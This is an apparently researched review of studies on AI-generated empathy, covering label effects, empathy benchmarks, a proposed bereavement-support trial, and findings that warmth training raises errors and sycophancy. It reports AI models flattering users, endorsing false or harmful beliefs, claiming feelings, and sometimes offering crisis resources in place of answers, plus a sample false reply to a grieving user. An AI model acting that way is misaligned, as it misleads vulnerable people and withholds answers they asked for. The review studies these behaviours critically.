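*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described emotional situations from their own lives. An AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. Participants rated the supposedly human replies as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them. The result held across different models, reply lengths and delays.

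An AI had written the replies under both labels, so better human writing can't explain the difference. Participants who suspected the supposed human had used AI also gave lower ratings, but that finding is weaker because a disappointing reply may have made them suspicious.

The label mattered most for replies that emphasised sharing a feeling or caring. In one of the nine studies, according to Harvard D3, participants rated replies built around understanding almost the same under either label. Learning that an AI wrote the reply should therefore lower readers' ratings of "My heart is breaking with you" a lot but barely change their ratings of "You keep going back to that flight". Almost all the chatbot users interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) saw AI empathy as a simulation, and most likewise said it differed from human empathy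 in sharing feelings and caring.

In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had onlookers read advice to someone facing a breakup. People wrote half of the advice and GPT-4 wrote the other half. The study varied the source label independently of the true source, so a label could be true or false. The onlookers rated the advice from 1 to 5 on three kinds of empathy, with one question for each.

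- *Cognitive empathy*: GPT-4's advice scored higher in both experiments, by 4.08 to 3.56 (d = 0.50) among 641 people and by 4.17 to 3.50 (d = 0.68) among 500.
- *Motivational empathy*: GPT-4 led again, by 4.23 to 3.92 (d = 0.34) and by 4.28 to 3.93. The paper gives d = 0.68 for the second gap, but the means and spreads imply about 0.4.
- *Emotional empathy*: there was no significant difference between the sources in either experiment.

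Festor and colleagues found little evidence of a bias against the AI label, and they present this as a challenge to results like Rubin and colleagues'. Their first experiment was a weak test of the label, though, because almost a third of the original participants couldn't recall what they had been told about authorship and had to be excluded. Even among the rest, average ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label on every measure and for both sources, although no difference met the researchers' strict threshold for significance.

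In the second experiment, where the label appeared on every page, the AI label lowered scores for emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 and for overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60. It had no significant effect on the other two measures.

The participants also had less reason to care about the source than Rubin and colleagues' participants did, because the breakup wasn't theirs. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to sound human and then chosen the 50 most human-sounding texts from each source. Their results are good evidence that the wording matters more than the label to an onlooker, but weaker evidence about how someone who has just described their own father's death would react.

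### What people rate and what they choose

Outside an experiment, people usually know whether they are writing to a person or a chatbot, and they choose between them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) gave participants that choice. In three of its four studies, people imagined a series of situations and each time picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or "AI". One situation was arriving to tell your father how much you cared about him and finding that he had died in his sleep. Participants then rated the reply, which actually came from the source they had chosen, on a seven-point scale.

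In the fourth study, participants described six situations of their own and chose a source for each. They later received up to two replies, one from each source they had chosen.

| Study | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
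| 3 | 195 | Selected writers and crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 | Online workers, answering participants' own situations | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The last column gives the lead in perceived empathy, except in Study 1, where it combines six ratings. Using better human writers reduced the AI's lead from more than 0.8 points to 0.18, so a tester's choice of writers can make the lead large or small.

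The preference for humans was consistent but not strong. Between 11 and 26 percent of participants in each study chose the AI most of the time. Some people may have tried both decks out of curiosity, which would pull the percentages towards 50. Many people still wanted a human reply when it took longer. BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* (2025) reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or weeks for one.

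A popular explanation is that people value the effort behind human empathy. Wenger and colleagues found that replies seemed more empathic when people thought they took more effort, and that this link was stronger for human replies. But participants thought the AI had put in more effort than the people had. They may have answered as if the AI were a person, since the question about effort makes little sense otherwise.

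Someone can consistently rate one source higher and choose the other, because a rating describes the message, while a choice can also reflect who the person wants to tell. In the Association for Psychological Science's article, the psychologist Desmond Ong says that empathy between people builds a relationship they can turn to later. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that someone might accept worse empathy from a person they know well. None of these experiments tested that, since the human writers were strangers. Most people whose father has died and whose brother is silent would probably turn first to a friend.

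### Whole conversations

*The Illusion of Empathy* (Liu, Giorgi and colleagues, 2024) reports the result that was unfavorable to chatbots. Crowd workers read a news article, wrote about how it affected them, discussed it by text with another worker or a chatbot, and then rated their partner. The analysis covered 96 conversations with chatbots and 59 between people.

| What participants rated | Human partner | Chatbot |
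|---|---|---|
| Genuine empathy (1–7) | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Shared their emotions (0–4) | 2.37 | 1.62 |
| Saw their point of view (0–4) | 2.66 | 2.33 |
| Related to the situation (0–4) | 2.70 | 2.04 |
| Closeness (1–6) | 4.23 | 4.28 |

The gap was smallest for understanding, as we would expect from the label experiments. Participants felt equally close to both kinds of partner. After accounting for perceived empathy, Liu and colleagues found that participants rated the overall quality of conversations with chatbots higher.

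The design of the test could explain why the chatbots seemed to write good single messages but disappoint over a whole conversation. The word "Bot" appeared before each of their messages. The main question asked whether the partner had *genuine* empathy, which a participant could answer "no" on principle after an excellent conversation. The chatbots also had instructions to write at most two sentences at a time and, if greeted, to ask about the article instead of the person's feelings. Since the topic was a news story, few participants can have needed comforting.

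A better test would vary these features separately, with people who have something on their minds. *SENSE-7* (2025) takes a step toward this by offering a dataset of how users themselves perceive empathy in sustained conversations with AI.

### Fitting the results together

*AI-Generated Empathy* (Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues, 2026), a review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, reports that people rate AI-written language as more empathic than human writing, but rate a text as less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. It also describes a paradox in which people tend to prefer human empathy even when they rate the AI's higher. The review covers 23 studies, according to APS Observer's *Teaching*. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite its pooled estimate of the AI's advantage, an effect size of 0.54 from 19 comparisons, all of which favoured the AI.

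The two effects can be put into a simple sum:

AI's lead with honest labels = lead without labels − cost of the labels

In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' experiment with the crisis-line volunteers, labels cut GPT-4's lead by just over half, from 0.83 points to 0.38. With the selected online workers, its lead fell from 0.65 to 0.27.

Labeling replies as AI-written can also eliminate their advantage over human replies. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) gave people replies to difficult situations in their own lives, varying both whether an AI or a human wrote the reply and which of the two it was attributed to. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues' summary of the results, the AI's replies made people feel more heard overall, but when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans.

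The two-sentence limit may have reduced the chatbots' lead, and the question about genuine empathy may have made the label lower ratings more. This explanation of Liu and colleagues' result is plausible but untested. Combining the chatbots' lead with the label's effect also leaves out the preference for human company, so a tester should measure choices as well as ratings.

APS Observer notes that many of the studies in the review were short and that few examined how culture, loneliness or well-being changes the result. These gaps matter for emotional support because a lonely person who talks to the same agent every night for six months may come to care more or less about the label.

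### Benchmarks and model judges

Paying people to hold and rate thousands of conversations is expensive, so many benchmarks, such as EQ-Bench3 and the Sentient Benchmark, use a language model as the judge or as a simulated user.

Recent models' scores depend heavily on who defines the right answer. The top score was 88 percent on DistressBench, which uses clinicians' criteria, but only 0.28 out of 1 on AttuneBench, which uses people's own reports of their feelings. The two benchmarks test different skills, so neither score is a general measure of empathy.

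Model judges can also be right on average but wrong about individual users. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full text of participants' conversations without telling it which partners were chatbots. It rated humans more empathetic than chatbots on average (4.98 versus 4.10), as the participants had. But across individual conversations, its ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with theirs, so its score for a conversation barely predicted how empathetic that participant had found their partner.

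Some of this disagreement comes from the participants. One person may give a 4 where another would give a 6, and a single question is a noisy measure, so even a perfect judge couldn't reach a correlation of 1. Style may also have affected GPT-4o's judgments, since it could tell people from chatbots 61 percent of the time.

Automatic scoring of particular kinds of empathy did little better. Liu and colleagues also used classifiers based on Sharma and colleagues' three mechanisms. Chatbots scored higher than people for emotional reactions but lower for interpretations. Among the chatbots, higher interpretation scores went with slightly lower ratings from participants (a correlation of −0.19). Training an agent to raise that score might make users feel less understood.

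Other model judges have matched human judgments much more closely when ranking whole models on EIBench and when checking replies against specific criteria on DistressBench.

The difference probably comes from what the judges had to do. Ranking models means averaging over many conversations, which cancels out random errors but not a bias that affects every conversation, such as a preference for long replies or for the judge's own style. It is also easier to check whether a reply gives a crisis line's number than whether a stranger felt understood.

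A model judge is therefore useful for comparing two versions of an agent, as long as people have checked its ranking, but it is a poor substitute for asking the user whether a particular conversation helped.

### A test plan

Suppose a company wants to know whether its agent can support bereaved people by text as well as trained volunteers can. The numbers below are illustrative, but a real plan should set equally specific ones before the test starts.

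The company recruits 960 adults who lost someone close in the past two years and are not in crisis. A clinician is on call throughout. At least a quarter of the participants must score high on a loneliness questionnaire, and the company reports their results separately. Forty volunteers provide the human support and hold 12 conversations each, so that one unusually good or tired volunteer can't decide the outcome.

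**Conditions.** Chance decides which of four groups each person joins.

| | Knows the source from the start | Learns the source at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 240 people | 240 people |
| Trained volunteer | 240 people | 240 people |

Participants are never told anything false about who is writing to them, because telling a grieving person that a machine is human would be hard to justify. Instead, they agree beforehand that they may not learn until afterwards whether they talked to the agent or a volunteer. Each conversation lasts 30 minutes, and messages are limited to 80 words. Participants also know in advance that the agent's replies arrive at the same pace as the volunteers'.

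**Measures.** The main measure is how far participants felt heard, from 1 to 7, when they look back a week later. By then, some of the glow of a flattering reply should have worn off. The company also measures:

- whether they felt that their partner understood them, shared their feelings and cared, as three separate ratings
- their distress before the conversation, just after it and a week later
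- whether they would choose the agent immediately or a volunteer in two days for a second conversation, which the company then provides
- how often the agent claimed something it couldn't know, such as that an earlier flight would have made no difference, according to two people who read every transcript

A model can also score the transcripts, but the company should use the model's scores only after comparing them with the participants' ratings within each group.

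**Sample size.** The company decides that being half a point worse than the volunteers is the most it will accept. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the number of people it needs in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 189

The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent, and the 1.28 gives an agent that is truly as good as the volunteers a 90 percent chance of passing. Recruiting 240 allows for a fifth to drop out before the final questionnaire. If the volunteers differ a lot in skill, the company will need more volunteers and more participants.

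The main comparison is between the two groups who know the source, since people using the agent would know it too. The agent fails if the 95 percent confidence interval for its average rating minus the volunteers' extends below −0.5. With 190 people left in each group, the interval extends about 0.3 points either side of the observed difference. If the agent averages 5.5 and the volunteers 5.6, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.2, and the agent passes. If the agent averages 5.3 instead, the interval runs from −0.6 to 0, and it fails because the test hasn't ruled out a gap of more than 0.5 points.

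The agent also fails, whatever its ratings, if it makes unfounded claims about the death in five or more of its 480 conversations. An agent that made such claims to 2 percent of users would make them in about ten of these conversations. If the readers recognised every case, they would have roughly a 96 percent chance of finding at least five.

The groups who learn only at the end whether they talked to the agent or a volunteer help to explain why the agent's ratings fall short. If the agent matches the volunteers in those groups but is rated lower when people know what it is, rewriting its replies may not help much, and the company might offer it only when no volunteer is free. If it is rated lower in both comparisons, the problem is probably in the conversations, and the company can look for it in the transcripts.

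## What warmth does to accuracy

An agent can make a grieving person feel heard while telling them something false. Empathy ratings don't detect such errors, and training an agent to be warm may make them more common.

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how warmth affects accuracy. They define *warmth* as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer friendly intent. They expected warmth to reduce accuracy because people often soften hard truths or tell white lies to keep a relationship pleasant, and language models learn from what people write.

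### Five models and their warmer versions

The team started with 3,667 replies from 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in the voice of a close, caring friend, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewrites: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the new versions sounded warmer.

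The original and warm versions gave free-text answers to questions from four tests, which covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers against a key. In an example from the university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), a user asks whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model replies that they were and that the evidence is overwhelming, while the warm one replies that opinions differ.

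Warm models made more errors on all four tests, from 4.9 percentage points more on TriviaQA to 8.6 more on MedQA. The researchers also added sentences to the questions that expressed a feeling, such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or stated a wrong answer that the user believed.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
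| Admiration for the model | 5.24 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figure for sadness matters most for emotional support, since sad users are the ones a support agent mainly talks to.

Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap for false beliefs, because warm models also make more errors when the user states no belief. The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher) puts the gap at 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so the belief itself added about 3.4 points.

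### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, which is more than most of these averages. The preprint's results for each model on 18 versions of the message, two of which appear here, explain the difference.

| Model | Extra errors, question alone | Extra errors, sadness and a false belief |
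|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 27.5 |

Only about a third of the combinations of model and message show an increase of at least 10 points, and the largest is Qwen-32B's 27.5. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models, stays between about 2 and 8. The range in the abstract therefore describes the worst-affected models and messages, while the typical increase is closer to 7 points.

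The press release adds to the confusion by reporting percentage points as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". If a model's error rate rises from 10 to 17 percent, it makes 70 percent more mistakes, though the increase is only 7 percentage points. In relative terms, the average increase across the four tests was 60 percent.

### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues also gave the warm models standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Most did about as well as before, although Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. But the knowledge test was multiple choice, and warmth may reduce accuracy mainly in free text, where a model can be vague.

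Length explains very little of the gap in errors between warm and original replies. Warm replies averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the originals, and each extra 100 characters was associated with an error rate 0.32 points lower. That 143-character difference would account for about half a point, and the gap was still 6.99 points after adjusting for length. The adjustment doesn't show whether warm replies devote more of their length to comfort and less to the answer.

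In a more informative control, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations with every reply rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and neutral. The effect on error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, so neither the conversations nor fine-tuning in general can explain why those models became less accurate when trained to be warm. The control still doesn't isolate warmth, because the cold replies may have differed from the warm ones in other ways. Training on them also taught the models to answer directly, which could improve accuracy on its own.

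The warm rewrites may have changed the content as well as the tone. The researchers checked 50 of the 3,667 by hand. If GPT-4o had blurred a fact in 2 percent of them, or about 73 replies, a random sample of 50 would have a 36 percent chance of including none of those replies. The preprint's cold replies are some reassurance, because GPT-4o made them by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so a wrong date would probably have survived in both sets. But a needless hedge or an exaggerated reassurance might have been removed with the warmth, in which case only the warm models would have learned it.

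Ibrahim and colleagues prompted three models to be warm without retraining them, which avoids the rewrites. They found a similar loss of accuracy, but it was smaller and less consistent. In the preprint, the warm prompt made Llama-70B 4.4 points *more* accurate on plain questions, but 3.7 points less accurate when the user was sad and believed something false. Qwen-32B lost accuracy in both cases. The rewrites therefore can't fully explain the loss, which clearly depends on the model and the situation.

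Newer models have replaced all five, and companies may balance warmth and accuracy more carefully in training than this experiment did. The results are most relevant to developers who use simple fine-tuning to give a companion app a friendly personality.

### Training on the unchanged replies

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control that the first experiment lacked. They trained some models on unchanged ChatGPT replies and others on warm rewrites of them. The table shows the models' average scores across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA.

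| Model | Original | Trained on unchanged replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Training on the unchanged replies lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the drop to a mismatch between the training data, which consists of long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

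This is a serious objection, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, and used about ten times as many conversations. In the *Nature* study, only the small Llama-8B lost general knowledge, and cold fine-tuning did little harm to the larger models. Two of the three tests in the table were multiple choice, a format in which warm models had mostly stayed accurate before. The sycophancy test could show little worsening because the original Llama already sided with the user in 96 percent of cases. Training the larger models on unchanged replies would help show how much of the damage comes from warmth.

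Shi and colleagues also placed sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks before or after factual questions. The original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 percent, partly because the model sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer. However, the emotional remarks improved every tested model's score on an honesty test, which checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

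### Advice that takes the user's side

Some questions, such as whether a person was right to stop speaking to their brother, have no answer to look up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy in such cases in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They compared 11 models with human judgments and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did.

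For general advice questions, human answers endorsed the user's actions or plans in 39 percent of cases. The models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to The Decoder, and 48 points higher on average. The models also sided with 51 percent of people whom Reddit forum readers had judged to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47 percent of actions that were deceptive, illegal or otherwise harmful. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49, so the headline figure of "49 percent more often" is probably a gap in percentage points. If so, the headline wording understates the difference.

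The model's agreement with the user is often hard to notice. In an example from Stanford (2026), a user had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed their answers on seven-point scales, compared with the critical ones.

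| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, human or AI label | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a sycophantic one. But participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use the same source again. Training on user ratings would therefore tend to reinforce sycophancy.

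The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more apologetic. They also measured intentions just after one exchange. The human baseline is debatable, since a close friend might take someone's side more often than strangers on Reddit do. In their response to a letter in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect.

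The first experiment is the most useful for designers because it varied tone separately from agreement. A warm, human-like style didn't significantly change how strongly people felt they were right or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from what the reply endorsed, so making an agent colder wouldn't fix bad advice.

### Separating warmth from agreement

Warmth and agreement may go together in a model because they often go together in human writing, or because the people who rate replies reward both. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how this could work inside the model. Suppose training shifts the model's internal activity by a distance *d* in the direction that represents warmth. It then also shifts the activity towards compliance by:

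shift towards compliance = d × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two directions. At 60 degrees half of the shift carries over, and at 90 degrees none does. The measured overlap was large in Llama-3.1-8B but small in the Mistral and Qwen models, even before fine-tuning. These measurements concerned compliance with harmful requests, which may work differently from agreeing with false beliefs. Still, they suggest that the link between warmth and giving in varies between models.

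The easiest remedy is a better prompt. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2 to 62.0 percent, though some of the drop may be due to strict marking of reworded answers. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics gave the best score of the eight they tried. But no prompt reduced sycophancy much, and even with the best one, the model agreed with users' opinions 89 percent of the time.

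Developers can also change the training data. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of kind disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but did not test this. Shi and colleagues tested a similar approach, training models on 4,803 examples whose tone depended on the task: direct for mathematics, firm when a user held a mistaken view, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. They trained other models on warm answers to the same questions. On the test of honesty under pressure, the models with varied tones averaged 52 percent, the uniformly warm models 35 percent and the original models 50 percent.

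That is evidence that uniform warmth can itself be a drawback, although in the experiment with ChatGPT conversations, models trained on the warm replies were more honest than those trained on the unchanged ones. The uniformly warm models also nearly always scored highest for empathy. Choosing a tone by task doesn't solve the hardest case, because the message about the father needs both warmth and correction in the same reply.

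Including truthfulness in the reward is more promising. Shi and colleagues trained one small model with a reward that focused on empathy and left out correctness. The model became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty declined. The appraisal-based EmoLLM, whose reward also covered factual reliability, improved in both empathy and medical accuracy. This is the best evidence here that empathy and accuracy can improve together, though the medical questions didn't test whether the model would correct a grieving user. By contrast, steering Claude away from warm emotions reduced its sycophancy but made it harsher.

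OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because of concerns about sycophancy. It admitted that some versions had been "overly flattering or agreeable" and said it was building more guardrails for honesty, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Withdrawing the update doesn't show that the next version can disagree kindly. Cheng and colleagues want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before release. Those tests should include long conversations, since Dana Calacci, who studies the social impact of AI, told Scientific American that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people interact with a model.

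### Two replies about the flight

Suppose the person whose father died adds that he had a stroke, and that the hospital said no treatment could have saved him at any point. The person still believes their father would have lived if they had flown home sooner.

A warm and false reply might be: "I'm so sorry. You're right, he'd still be here if you'd caught an earlier flight, and it hurts this much because you loved him."

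A warm and accurate reply might be: "I'm so sorry about your dad. An earlier flight might have given you more time with him, and it makes sense if you miss that time terribly. But from what the hospital told you, getting there sooner couldn't have saved him, and you didn't cause his death."

The second reply contradicts the person but is no less kind. It also acknowledges that they did lose time with him, the part of their regret that is based on fact.

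This case is easy because the truth is comforting. If the hospital had said that earlier treatment would probably have worked, and the person could have got him there in time, the agent shouldn't deny it. It could still point out that the person didn't know how ill he was when they chose the flight, if they had said so. If nobody has mentioned the cause of death, as in the original message, the accurate reply is less satisfying: "I don't know whether an earlier flight would have changed anything. Did the doctors tell you what happened?"

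## Whether apparent empathy misleads users about the machine

The two replies about the stroke, one false and one accurate, both begin with "I'm so sorry." Taken literally, those words report a feeling. A user could come away from the accurate reply with the truth about the flight and a wrong idea of what had just comforted them. They might wrongly believe any of four things:

- that a person is writing
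- that the machine feels something
- that it cares about them and will act on their behalf
- that it understands them better than it does

People can hold one of these beliefs without the others. For example, someone may know that they are typing to software and still half expect it to notice if they stop.

### How many people hold each belief

People who open ChatGPT or a companion app know it is software, so few of them can think a person is writing. The mistake is more likely when a company gives its chatbot a human name without saying that it is a chatbot. In the source-label experiments, participants rated an AI's reply more highly when researchers told them a person had written it, so at least some must have believed the label.

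Apparent empathy can also be only partly misleading, as when a friend writes sincere condolences and has an AI polish them. Perry (2026), in *Empathy as a predictive signal*, notes that people value an empathic reply less if they believe an AI has edited it. Recipients who aren't told about the editing can't make that adjustment.

Estimates of how many people think chatbots feel depend heavily on the question. TechRadar's *Survey says most believe generative AI is conscious* reports that 67 percent of the 300 people in a 2024 University of Waterloo study believed ChatGPT could reason, feel and be aware in some form. It would be fairer to say that a third of participants ruled the idea out, because the 67 percent includes everyone who answered above 1 on a scale from 1 to 100, and even an answer of 5 would count as belief.

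The Sentience Institute got a lower figure with a more direct question. It surveyed 3,500 Americans for *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), and one-fifth of them thought some AI was already sentient, according to BroBible. Both surveys are more than two years old, so they predate most of the systems people now talk to.

Nobody has settled whether current models feel anything, so these respondents aren't certainly wrong. The mistake is to infer the feeling from sympathetic words.

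The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University has published newer figures on caring and understanding. It found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI models. In May 2026 it surveyed 1,000 people who had used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes.

| Statement | Strongly or somewhat agree |
|---|---|
| AI gives me the support I need | 59% |
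| AI understands me as a person | 43% |
| AI understands me better than most people | 39% |
| Losing access to AI would be a personal loss | 38% |
| AI cares about my well-being | 36% |

If 36 percent of that 27 percent think AI cares about them, they make up about one in ten American adults online. Some may only mean that the company designed the AI to be considerate, and those who answered "somewhat agree" may have a lot of doubt.

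Users may also be misled about what the machine will do after the conversation ends, which may matter more. "I'll check on you tomorrow" is true only if the company has given the agent a way to send a message then. *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth* (Bhat and Long, 2025) recorded Claude telling a lonely user "I'm here for you." A friend who wrote that would probably come over if things got worse. One user in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described imagining that the bots would find them in the middle of something difficult and help them through it. That user knew it was imagination, but someone in danger who half believed it might put off calling anyone.

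The clearest evidence that people overestimate a machine's understanding comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. Most of them discussed personal matters with an AI every other day, and those who talked to a neutral or sycophantic AI felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed. Yet the system kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so the AI had no more information about them on the last day than on the first, though participants may have become better at explaining themselves.

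The 39 percent who feel better understood by AI than by most people are harder to call mistaken. Models have done slightly better than human readers at naming the emotions in strangers' posts, though neither did well. Most people have also never met the user, so understanding the user better than they do is a low bar. AI should instead be compared with a brother or a close friend, who knows things the user has never typed.

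### Knowing it is a machine and feeling understood

Bhat and Long distinguish *emotional plausibility*, the illusion that a system understands feelings, from *emotional truth*, the user's recognition that the system has none. A user can experience both at once. Bhat and Long cite middle-school students who called ChatGPT "supportive" and "understanding" while acknowledging that it was artificial.

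Bhat and Long held ten conversations with each of six chatbots in early 2025 to see what encourages the illusion. They noted warm phrases, personal names, recall of earlier conversations, and replies that appear gradually, as if someone were typing. They regard the gradual typing as a theatrical effect added to a finished reply, which is mostly unfair because a language model produces its reply piece by piece. The audit recorded only what the chatbots did, so it can't show which of these features changed what users believed.

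### Whether a display of empathy is deceptive

Most of the systems in this dispute would identify themselves as machines if asked, so the charge of deception concerns what their words imply. In *The Illusion of Empathy? Notes on Displays of Emotion in Human-Computer Interaction*, Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024) start from a definition of empathy. Person A empathises with person B's emotion if B feels it, A believes that B feels it, and this belief causes A to feel it too.

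In the example of the message about the father, the user feels grief, and the agent represents that grief well enough to respond. Nothing establishes the last condition, that the agent feels grief itself. Cuadra and colleagues use "display" rather than "express" for an agent's empathy, because "express" implies that there is something inside to let out. They call these displays potentially deceptive, and exploitative at worst. At a conference that Nautilus covered, Perry said that when a chatbot claims to feel your pain, "it's just faking it."

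Cuadra and colleagues distinguish two ways apparent empathy can mislead users, both observed in Google Assistant. When asked whether it felt lonely, it replied "sometimes but I get through it," which invites the user to feel sorry for a program. When the user said they were lonely, it said that sharing this was a big step and offered to look up some tips. The second reply claims no feeling, but it sounds sincere even though Google's programmers wrote it in advance.

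They also tested whether displays of empathy reflect any judgment about the person receiving them. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, prompts from people with 65 different identities. When instructed to be empathetic, the models were as sympathetic to people with hateful ideologies as to the people those ideologies target. This is weaker evidence of hollow empathy than it looks, because a good counsellor might also comfort a despairing extremist before arguing with him, although the counsellor would have decided to do so.

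*In praise of empathic AI*, by Michael Inzlicht and three colleagues, is the best-known defence of apparent empathy in machines. They argue that feeling heard can do someone good whatever the source. Users can feel cared for by a chatbot they know is simulating care, just as viewers become involved with television characters they know are invented. People also tell virtual agents things they would hide from other people, because they worry less about being judged. The paper cites an experiment in which people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a person.

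The same article condemns hiding the source as "dishonest and manipulative." So both sides want users to know they are talking to a machine, but they disagree about whether knowing is enough.

The comparison with fiction holds for comfort, since someone who feels better after a kind reply, and knows a machine wrote it, has lost nothing. It fails when the user makes a decision based on the fiction, which is when their beliefs about the machine matter most. Viewers don't skip a doctor's appointment because a television character promised to look after them. But if the person whose father died stops ringing a friend because the agent will "always be there," they are relying on a promise that nobody made.

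### Placebos

A doctor who gives out sugar pills as painkillers lies to the patients, even those whose pain goes away. In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, Mark Thornton compares machine empathy to placebos and argues that even clear benefits may not justify adopting it.

This is a convincing argument against concealing that a chatbot is a machine. It is weaker against a chatbot that is openly labeled as a machine, because some placebos help patients who know what they are taking. Some of the benefit of an AI's reply also remains when the reply is accurately labeled, so that part doesn't depend on deception. In Yin's experiment, people felt equally heard by an AI and by a person when the labels were true.

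The placebo analogy also leaves out the content of a reply. A sugar pill has no active ingredient, but a question like "Did the doctors tell you what happened?" may lead the user to ask the hospital and learn something that eases their guilt.

Thornton has another reason for caution, which applies even if chatbots don't deceive users. He told the Association for Psychological Science that at least as much effort should go into giving people good human empathy, and that fewer people would turn to AI if they had it.

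### Empathy as a sign of commitment

A friend who stays up until two in the morning to talk about the user's father gives comfort and also shows that they will probably help next time. Perry argues that one function of empathy is to change what people expect about closeness and future commitment, and that it does this less well when it takes little effort, is automated or is handed to someone else. *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026), a psychology conference abstract, reports experiments that varied how much effort the storyteller and the responder made. Perceived effort from a human strongly predicted how much empathy, trust and support people reported.

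A machine may well be more dependable than a friend, but only at replying. It answers at any hour, and 20 percent of the people in the Elon survey said that their AI companion is at times more reliable or supportive than friends or family. But it can't come to a funeral, and a company decides whether it will still be available next year. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research on Replika, whose users reported intense feelings of loss when the company abruptly changed the bot or ended the relationship.

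Tagesson and Stenseke, replying to an earlier version of Perry's case, object that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on the recipient's attitude. For example, a parent's empathy is good for a child whether or not the child sees the parent as genuinely empathetic. That seems right, but much of the good comes from what the parent does next, such as feeding the child or taking them to a doctor, so the example supports Perry's case at least as much as it weakens it.

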